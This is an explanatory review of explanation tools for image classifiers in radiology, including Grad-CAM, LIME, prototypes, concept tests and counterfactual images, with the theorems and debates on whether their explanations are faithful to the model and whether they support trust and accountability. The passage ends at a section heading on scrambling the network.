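# Explanation Tools for Deployed Image Classifiers: Accountability and Misplaced Trust

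## What explanation tools show, and what they are expected to do

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns a label, such as "pneumonia", to an image. Classifiers are used to read X-rays, assess moles and scan camera footage. Many come with software that produces an explanation, which is output meant to show why the classifier gave its label. The explanation may be a coloured overlay, a set of similar images, an altered copy of the image or a short text. Researchers hope explanations will let outsiders find a classifier's faults and hold somebody to account for them, and help users judge when to trust a label. Both hopes are harder to fulfil because an explanation can look right without reflecting how the classifier arrived at its label.

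A well-known early example from radiology is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which describes a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map. The map is laid over the X-ray, and its warm colours mark the regions that supposedly influenced the label. The patient in the paper's opening X-ray has pneumonia, and the classifier gives the right label. According to the caption, the map highlights the areas most indicative of the disease.

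From this heat map, a doctor may want to conclude that the label is right, a patient that the diagnosis is based on something in her lungs, and a safety inspector that the classifier responds to disease rather than a quirk of the hospital's equipment. The heat map alone supports none of these conclusions. The software produces one whether the label is right or wrong, and a coloured patch marks an area that may contain several things, without showing which one influenced the label.

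Rajpurkar and colleagues had much better evidence for the labels than for the maps. They compared the labels with those of four radiologists on 420 X-rays. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. For the maps, they printed examples with captions by a radiologist. One example shows a patient with a collapsed lung and a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat it. According to the caption, the classifier detected the abnormal lung. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) that classifiers for collapsed lung have also learned to rely on the drains, so a coarse patch of colour on that side of the chest could mean that the classifier detected either the lung or the drain.

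### From pixels to a label

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. CheXNet is a convolutional neural network with 121 layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the output of the layers before it. Each filter produces a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger structures. The feature maps get smaller deeper in the network. In several common networks, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size CheXNet uses, ends up as feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds roughly to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

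CheXNet then averages each final feature map into a single number, multiplies that number by a weight, and adds up the results to get the class score for pneumonia. A fixed function converts the score into a probability, and a threshold on the probability determines the label. A classifier with many classes computes one score for each and compares them.

Training adjusts the weights image after image so that the probabilities move closer to the labels in the training data. CheXNet's training data came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays whose labels other researchers had extracted from radiology reports with software. Those labels name a disease but not its location, so nothing in the training ties the score to the diseased tissue. The model can use any pattern that predicts the label, including a shortcut, which is a cue that appears with the label in the training data but has nothing to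 do with the condition, such as a hospital's marker on the film.

### Heat maps

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning they compute an explanation for a finished model. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented an early heat map of this sort. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The heat map shows the absolute size of the gradient at every pixel (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels).

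Such a map measures sensitivity, so the pixels that are bright in the map are those where a slight change would move the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to coincide with the object in the picture, which is plausible but is an additional assumption. The map also uses absolute values, so a pixel whose brightening would raise the score for pneumonia looks the same as one whose brightening would lower it.

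Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on feature maps instead of pixels and has become one of the most widely used methods in radiology. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. The software first computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, and averages it over each map to get one weight per map:

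$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative value to zero, an operation that engineers write as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the small grid to the size of the image and colours it in. CheXNet's maps come from Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping, which uses the weights of the network's last layer directly and so works only for networks that end the way CheXNet does. Grad-CAM does not require that ending or any retraining.

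A two-by-two example can be worked by hand. Let there be two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −1:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The weighted sum has 2 in the top left corner and −2 in the bottom right. Setting negatives to zero leaves

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heat map shows only one warm corner. It leaves out the pattern in the bottom right corner, which counted just as heavily against the class. Suppose further that the network ends as CheXNet does and that 0.5 and −1 are the weights of its last layer. The two maps average 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. This corresponds to a probability of one half, because the evidence for and against the class is exactly balanced, but the heat map shows only the evidence for it.

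Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to locate the object that belongs to a class, and negative values are likely to belong to other objects, such as the dog in a picture that the network has labelled "cat". Without this step, their maps located objects less well. The choice makes sense for a photograph of two animals, but a doctor reading an X-ray would want to see the evidence against pneumonia. They also describe a variant that shows the evidence against a class by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would highlight only the bottom right corner. Users can see this second map only if their software offers it. The averaging step also loses information, which limits what a Grad-CAM map can establish.

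Many newer classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them using "attention" weights. Other methods explain these models by building heat maps from the attention weights or tracing relevance back through the layers. The resulting picture looks much the same to the user.

It is also unclear which question a heat map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps, another name for heat maps, are for. Asking why the label is "husky" is different from asking why it is "husky" and not "shih-tzu", and the fur texture that settles the second question may be useless for explaining why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A doctor who looks at a map for pneumonia may well be asking why the label is pneumonia and not fluid from heart failure, but the usual map addresses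 only the evidence for pneumonia.

### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct way to learn whether a region matters is to cover it and run the classifier again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this test on photographs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, turns it into a general method. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, produces many copies with random selections of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which each patch has one weight and copies close to the original count for more. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

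$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the image $x$, and the second penalises complexity. The user sees the few patches with the largest weights.

The resulting claim is local. Around this one image, the presence of these patches raises the probability of the label. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no choice of patches can express a classifier's rule of labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro". An X-ray classifier that responds to the overall exposure of the film would pose the same problem.

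Other methods in this family look for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of pixels a sufficient explanation if the classifier keeps its label when everything else is masked, and if no smaller part of the set would achieve this. A sufficient explanation is also complete if masking the set itself changes the label. These definitions describe what the classifier does under masking, so anyone who can run it can check whether a set of pixels meets them.

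### Similar images and prototypes

An explanation may also point to other cases. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described an experiment with a simulated AI tool that could explain its advice on an X-ray either by drawing a box around the suspicious area or by showing similar images from earlier cases. The second format is similar to how radiologists learn, but the retrieved images may resemble the new one in ways that did not affect the label.

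*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images using the same comparisons it gives as explanations. The network stores prototypes, ten for each class in their experiments, each tied to a patch of a training image. Given a new image, it measures the distance between each prototype and every cell of a 7-by-7 grid of image features, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score. Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a stored head of that species scores 3.954, and the best match to the head of a Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447. The explanation takes the form "this part looks like that part". Chen and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc heat maps, which in their view do not explain how a network reaches its decisions.

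Even so, the user has to guess how the two image patches are alike. The network compares lists of feature values, but the user sees only two pictures, and two patches of plumage may match in colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows several training patches for each prototype, so that the user can notice, for instance, that they all share one shade of blue.

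### Named concepts

Another group of methods starts from concepts that people such as doctors already use, rather than from pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of these, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The analyst collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images; in some of the paper's experiments, about 30 pictures were enough. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the values they produce in one layer of the network, and the direction that separates them represents the concept. For each image of the class under study, such as zebras, the software computes whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which it would, so if the zebra score would rise for 80 of 100 zebra pictures,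 the TCAV score for stripes is 0.8.

Any set of pictures yields some direction, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The score counts only whether the effect is positive, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. More important for the patient with the X-ray, the score describes a whole class of images, not a single image. An inspector could use TCAV to test whether the hospital's marker tends to push X-rays towards "pneumonia", but would need another method to find out whether it did so in one woman's case.

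### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of the image changed just enough to alter the classifier's label. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, phrase the underlying question as "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" The altered image shows what has to change, while a heat map only marks a location. For example, the haze in the lower lung thins out and the label changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy". If the label instead changes when the hospital's marker fades, the user has found that the classifier relies on a shortcut. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) showed radiologists the change as a short animation between the two versions, with a heat map of the pixels that differ.

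The software that produces the altered image is usually itself a neural network, trained to generate realistic pictures. Kelly and colleagues object that this uses one black box to explain another. When the generated X-ray shows a clearer lung, the change may reflect what the classifier responds to or merely what the generator has learned about healthy chests. Their own method uses no generator. To explain why a brain scan was labelled "no tumour", it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour", takes the pixel values that were sufficient for that label, and shifts a small region of the first scan towards those values until the label changes. The result may not look like a real tumour. They consider this acceptable and even useful for an audit, because a medically meaningless edit that flips the label reveals the kind of fault an auditor is looking for. A doctor who wants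 to reason about disease would need more realism.

### Text explanations

Language models that accept images can write a rationale next to the label, for instance that an opacity in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia. This is the easiest format to read and the most ambitious, since it offers a reason in a doctor's own terms. Durak and colleagues warn that such text may not reveal the underlying computation and may be a rationalisation after the fact. They recommend that evaluators check separately whether the text is clinically useful, factually accurate, grounded in the image and faithful to the process that produced the label. A text can pass the first three checks and fail the last, for example if the right lower lobe does contain an opacity but the model based its label on a marker in the image.

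### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation, in any format, reflects what determined the classifier's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Durak and colleagues describe how an explanation can have one without the other. If a classifier relies on a scanner artefact and the heat map marks the artefact, the explanation is faithful but implausible, and it helps the user. If the map marks the lesion but the classifier based the label on something else, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and nobody can tell this by looking at the map. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes an "illusion of interpretability" that is strongest when the map agrees with clinical intuition.

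Plausibility is much easier to measure. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier with Grad-CAM maps, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified images. They gave an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 and judged that 93 maps focused wholly or partly on the lungs or chest, while nine showed attention to visible artefacts. These figures measure how well the maps match what clinicians expect to see. They cannot establish whether the lungs determined the label in the 93 cases, or the artefacts in the nine. The review also excluded misclassified images, where a persuasive map would do the most harm.

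Measuring how faithful an explanation is to the model requires changing the image or the model. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with their heat maps. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is weak, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 reached by the older methods they tested. It also only measures agreement between two explanation methods, since covering patches is itself an explanation method with flaws. They add that a completely faithful explanation would be the whole model, which no one could read. Any usable explanation therefore leaves things out, and should be judged by whether the omissions would have changed the reader's mind.

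### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the classifier, while reliance is acting on its advice. The two usually go together, but a tired doctor may follow a label she does not much believe, and a doctor who trusts the classifier may still check every case. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is deployed on real cases outside the laboratory. One convincing heat map can support trust in a single prediction at most.

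Reliance is good or bad depending on whether the advice was right, which gives four cases:

| | The user follows the label | The user rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The label is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The label is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

An explanation that helps users know when to trust a classifier should make them more likely to follow its right labels and less likely to follow its wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation makes them more likely to follow both, and average accuracy can hide the difference. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 80 out of 100 X-rays correctly, and a doctor follows 70 per cent of its labels, right and wrong alike. She follows 56 right labels and rejects 6 wrong ones, so she makes 62 correct decisions. Heat maps then persuade her to follow 90 per cent of both right and wrong labels.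 She now follows 72 right labels and rejects 2 wrong ones, so she makes 74 correct decisions. Her accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points, but the maps haven't helped her tell right labels from wrong ones, and she now accepts 18 wrong labels instead of 14. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong labels separately to show that explanations improved users' judgement.

### What people expect of explanations, and who receives them

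Explanation tools are commonly expected to support accountability and to help people adjust their trust to the quality of a system's advice. Accountability here means that an identifiable party must answer for the system's results and that others can check and contest them. Selvaraju and colleagues already had both uses in mind: explanations should expose failures in weak systems and establish "appropriate trust" in systems on a par with people. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* notes that opaque tools can lead to errors in both directions, either putting clinicians off or misleading them into trusting too much.

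Sceptics doubt that explanations can deliver either benefit. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are black boxes, so requiring explanations in practice means requiring post-hoc ones, which Babic and colleagues (2021) caution against in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve what their advocates promise for decisions about individual patients. Some of the promises were vague from the start. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* (2024) lists "Who is responsible if things go wrong?" among the questions that explanation research sets out to address. Responsibility depends on contracts, professional duties and law, and a heat map can at best be evidence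 in a dispute about it.

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow once it is clear who receives the explanation. Developers want to find faults across thousands of images. They have the model, the training data and time, so even an unreliable method can be useful if it suggests possible faults for them to test. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which patient identification numbers strongly predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Such a leak would be hard to detect from predictions alone, but an explanation that listed the number among its reasons would reveal it.

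Auditors, who check a classifier systematically for faults, need findings they can defend if the maker disputes them. They therefore need faithful explanations, results that others can repeat, and enough images to cover the relevant groups of patients. For auditors from outside the company, the choice of tools also depends on access. Grad-CAM and TCAV require the network's internal values, whereas LIME and the method of Kelly and colleagues require only the ability to submit images and read the results.

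A radiologist or dermatologist reviewing a single case has little time and cannot test whether the heat map is faithful to the classifier's computation. She needs it to warn her when the label is wrong. Durak and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate may support safe oversight here, although it does not explain how the classifier produced the label. They also see clinicians evaluating products that a hospital might adopt and reporting odd behaviour to the manufacturer. In both of these roles, clinicians' needs are closer to an auditor's.

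Patients whose X-rays are classified often see no explanation. To contest a result, a patient needs to know that a classifier was involved, what its label was based on, and who has the authority to reconsider it, though the law may guarantee her only part of this. Some researchers design explanations for people without medical training. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, chose counterfactual images for this purpose because they believed these convey a different kind of information from highlighted regions. Counterfactual explanation grew out of debates about automated decisions under data-protection law, where it can tell a rejected loan applicant what income would have been enough. A patient cannot act on learning that a clearer lung would have received a different label. She could use a counterfactual image only to support a complaint, if it showed that the label depended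 on something other than her lungs.

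## Proofs and arguments about what an explanation can establish

To support a patient's complaint, an explanation has to be true of the classifier that labelled her X-ray. Researchers can prove this for a few combinations of explanation method and network. For others, they have proved that the explanation can be false, or that it fits two classifiers with opposite behaviour equally well. A proof covers cases that nobody has tested, but it relies on assumptions that a particular product may not meet.

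### Where Grad-CAM's average goes wrong

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that a pattern may count for the class in one place and against it in another, and that Grad-CAM hides this by averaging the gradients over each feature map. Take one feature map $A$ and its gradients $G$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

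The average gradient is (3 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 0.5, so both upper cells get the value 1. Multiplying cell by cell instead gives +6 on the left and −2 on the right. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, which multiplies every cell by its own weight and adds up the results, the gradients are those weights and the products are exactly what the cells contribute to the class score. Grad-CAM therefore shows the right-hand cell as brightly as the left-hand one, even though the right-hand cell lowers the class score.

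The error is worse if the gradients are −1 in both upper cells and 5 in both lower cells. The average is then 2, so the map highlights the upper cells even though each lowers the score by 2. The lower cells have large gradients but contribute nothing, because the pattern does not occur there. A doctor would see the highlighted cells as evidence for pneumonia, although they lowered the network's pneumonia score.

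Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the average, multiplies each feature map by its gradients cell by cell and adds up the results:

$$\sum_f \frac{\partial s_m}{\partial A^f}\odot A^f$$

Here $s_m$ is the score for class $m$, $A^f$ is a feature map, and $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. They prove that for networks ending in one fully connected layer, the result matches how the network calculates the score.

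The counterexample does not apply to every Grad-CAM map. CheXNet and the standard versions of two common network families, ResNet and DenseNet, average each feature map before weighting it. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients, and the two methods give identical pictures at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to alter a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers. Anyone relying on a Grad-CAM map therefore has to know the structure of the network's final layers, which the map does not show.

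A faulty map also does not look faulty. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM and, for most kinds of object, judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53 per cent of the answers rated Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 26 per cent rated HiResCAM's as more focused. Grad-CAM's error can also make a sound classifier look bad. For the same network and the same chest CT scans with lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

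HiResCAM's guarantee is narrow too. The proof establishes which cells of the last convolutional layer raised the score. It doesn't establish which tissue or marking gave those cells their values, because by that layer each cell combines information from a larger part of the image than the block beneath it.

### Identical predictions, different gradients

Classifiers with several classes usually turn their scores $f_1, f_2, \dots$ into probabilities with a function called softmax:

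$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every score changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of $g$ but leaves the probabilities the same for every possible image. The probabilities stay the same because the numerator and denominator of the softmax are both multiplied by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels.

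Suppose a classifier gives an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a pneumonia score of $3x_1$ and a "healthy" score of $x_1$. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, $2x_1$, so the second pixel is irrelevant. Adding $5x_2$ to both scores changes no prediction, but the pneumonia score then has a gradient of 3 for the first pixel and 5 for the second. A gradient heat map of the kind Simonyan and colleagues introduced would show the irrelevant pixel as the brighter one. A maker could also subtract a hospital marker's contribution to the pneumonia score from every score, and the marker would vanish from the pneumonia map while still deciding the label.

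An auditor therefore cannot determine the gradients of the scores from predictions alone, however many they collect. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two scores, is a partial remedy because the added function cancels there as well. But Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradients of the loss, the penalty that training minimises, can differ widely between models whose losses are close. The argument about the added function does not apply to a classifier like CheXNet, which uses a reversible function to turn a single score into a probability, so the probability determines the score.

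Ordinary training does not add arbitrary functions on purpose, and gradient maps of ordinary networks often trace the object, even though the predictions don't require it. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this happens because the scores also encode, as a by-product of training, what images of each class typically look like. When they trained networks to strengthen this by-product, the gradient maps became more orderly and did better in their tests, and weakening it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a map that neatly outlines a lung may reflect what the network has learned about how chest X-rays look, rather than the features that distinguish pneumonia from health.

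### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its share in the output. Two popular methods compare the image with a baseline. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, moves towards the real image in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. SHAP credits each feature with its average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other features, while values from other images replace the missing ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit for every method that shares two properties with these two.

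The first property is completeness. The attributions $\Phi_j$ must add up to the difference between the model's output for the image $x$ and its average output over the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

The other is linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution its own function would receive alone. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME, nor does it cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to this difference.

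A model with a single pixel is enough to see the problem. Let its brightness in the image be 5 and let the baseline be black, 0. Three classifiers all give a score of 0 to black and 1 to the actual image, so completeness forces the same attribution, 1, in each case:

| Classifier | Score as the pixel brightens from black | Attribution at brightness 5 | Effect of brightening from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
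| A | Rises by 0.2 per step throughout | 1 | Score rises to 1.2 |
| B | Rises to 2 at brightness 4, then falls by 1 per step | 1 | Score falls to 0 |
| C | Rises to 1 at brightness 4, then stays level | 1 | No change |

Somebody who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether a brighter pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Gradients, the simpler method, can be used to distinguish these cases here, since their values at 5 are 0.2, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients work in general for sufficiently small changes, though they can also fail for larger ones.

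Their theorem extends the example to any image, any feature and any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. It assumes that the feature has room to vary around its present value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside that range, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

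Now suppose an inspector has a rule that reads the attribution and decides whether the classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right among the models that respond to the watermark, and its specificity is its lowest chance of being right among those that do not. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 on both. If an inspector's rule catches every classifier that uses the watermark, it will also raise a false alarm every time for some classifier that ignores it. The safety inspector likewise cannot tell from a high or zero attribution whether a classifier uses the hospital's marker, unless she knows more about the model.

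Bilodeau and colleagues assume a rich family of models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear feature attributions fail even for extremely simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which suit images better because a single pixel rarely means anything.

### Asking the classifier directly

An inspector who can run the classifier has an alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues prove to be reliable: vary the suspicious feature, run the classifier each time and see whether the output moves. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in the output that matters, $\delta$ the range over which the feature varies, and $L$ a limit on how fast the output can change. For one feature, after $n$ queries the test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

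$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The method raises no false alarms because it reports only observed changes. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $L$ = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries for a watermark of ten pixels. The guarantee also needs a value for $L$, which is hard to establish for a deep network.

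These numbers describe a search through every possible variation. An inspector with a specific suspicion needs far fewer queries. She can paint the marker out of each X-ray and run the classifier again, which takes one extra query per image. This test requires her to suspect the marker beforehand, and it answers her question only for those X-rays and that change.

### Recourse and stability

People affected by a decision may want to know what they could change to get a different one, which researchers call recourse. It also seems fair to give people with nearly identical images nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that these two demands can conflict. Whatever the user counts as a sufficient improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both always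 point towards an achievable improvement and change smoothly with the input.

To see why, suppose the model's output is $x^2$ and a user wants to raise it by at least 1 by moving at most 2 in either direction. Users above 0.75 have to move right, users below −0.75 have to move left, and users between these points can move either way. The explanation must change from "left" to "right" somewhere between them. If it changes continuously, it passes through zero, where it gives no advice to a user who could have succeeded by moving in either direction.

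Van Erven's struggle to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired the image example. A simulated website accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that didn't show how to get it accepted, although darkening the background would have worked.

Counterfactual images avoid this failure because they always show a change that works, if one is within reach. But they are unstable, so two people with almost the same image may get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over stability, and suggest showing several options at once. The theorem matters more for the railway passenger than for the patient, who cannot act on such advice. It also means that auditors should not treat a sharp difference between the explanations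 of two similar images as sufficient proof that a tool is defective.

### The case against explaining finished models

Some critics reject all post-hoc explanation, whatever the method. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that "explanations must be wrong". Like Selvaraju and colleagues, she reasons that only the whole model would be a completely faithful explanation. If explanations are right nine times out of ten, users can't tell which ones are wrong.

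For images, Rudin adds that a map of where the network is "looking" doesn't show what the network does with that part of the picture. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look almost the same. She warns that researchers who print maps only for the correct label create confidence in the explanation method and the classifier that may be unwarranted.

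Her alternative is a model designed so that people can follow how it works. She denies that such models must be less accurate, but her best evidence comes from tabular data. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. She concedes that deep learning brings major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there. For image models, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, with designs such as ProtoPNet.

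Rudin also proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Proving that no such interpretable model exists would be close to impossible. Rudin's milder version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task, which an auditor could check.

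Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam apply the objection to clinical care. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not why, so the clinician has to supply the reason herself, and she is likely to choose one that makes sense to her. They conclude that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations do. This means testing the classifier's labels on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data and on patients from elsewhere. The review *To explain or not to explain?* reports similarly that clinicians care more about sufficiently accurate, validated outputs than about how a system produced them. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

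Validation can also miss a classifier's reliance on hospital markers, because the classifier will pass if the test images carry the same markers as the training images. Testing on images from another hospital may reveal a drop in accuracy without showing what caused it.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, make a broader attack in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, where they describe post-hoc explanation as a paradox. If the simpler model used to explain the original is completely faithful, the original was never a black box. If it is not completely faithful, or nobody knows whether it is, it cannot justify trust. They want domain experts to verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, without making any claim about what happens inside it. They object to using explanations to win users' trust, but accept that the same tools are useful for finding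 bugs.

### Replies

Rudin's argument and the paradox both treat an incomplete explanation as if it were false. HiResCAM, applied to a network with one fully connected layer, describes the last step correctly but leaves out everything the earlier layers did. A set of pixels that passes Kelly and colleagues' test for a sufficient explanation is likewise incomplete but correct. It is still a valid objection that many explanations come without such a proof or check, and that users will read more into them than they contain.

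Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven criticisms and call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that explanations can help earlier by exposing a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. In their view, a classifier is more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because its users have to recognise and control its failures.

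However, Cinà and colleagues concede most of their case when the inputs are images. A clinician who learns that a prediction relied on a patient's weight and blood sugar can judge whether that is sensible, because those entries have a fixed meaning, which pixels lack. When a map highlights a kidney, they write, nobody can be sure that the network has recognised the kidney rather than something spurious in the same place. Their defence of explanations for individual patients therefore works better for health records than for X-rays.

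Another reply is that worst cases may be rare. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves that misleading models exist but does not show that training produces them, and they acknowledge that real data or training methods might add helpful structure. They looked for such structure first in a family of simple random curves, where they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on three standard collections of small images. None of the five methods they tested, including gradients and LIME, did much better than guessing at identifying which single pixels mattered or in which direction. These results are evidence against relying on pixel-by-pixel attributions. They are weaker evidence about heat maps of whole regions in large medical images, which need separate tests.

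Rudin herself gives the best example of what an imperfect explanation might do. Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network had picked up the word "portable", which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have revealed this. A heat map only has to make an inspector suspect the word. The inspector can then cover it and run the classifier again. If the label changes, she has found a fault, even if the map is unreliable. If the map highlights only the lungs, she has no comparable test, because she does not know what to cover.

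## Tests of explanations against known answers

Nobody has a list of a classifier's true reasons, so an inspector who covers a suspicious word still can't tell whether the heat map was right about the rest of the image. Researchers testing an explanation method therefore create cases where they know at least part of the answer. They scramble the network, which should change the map, or delete the highlighted pixels, which should make the classifier worse. They also plant cues that the network needs. When none of these tests is practical, they compare the map with a doctor's outline of the disease, which approximates the right answer.

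### Scrambling the network

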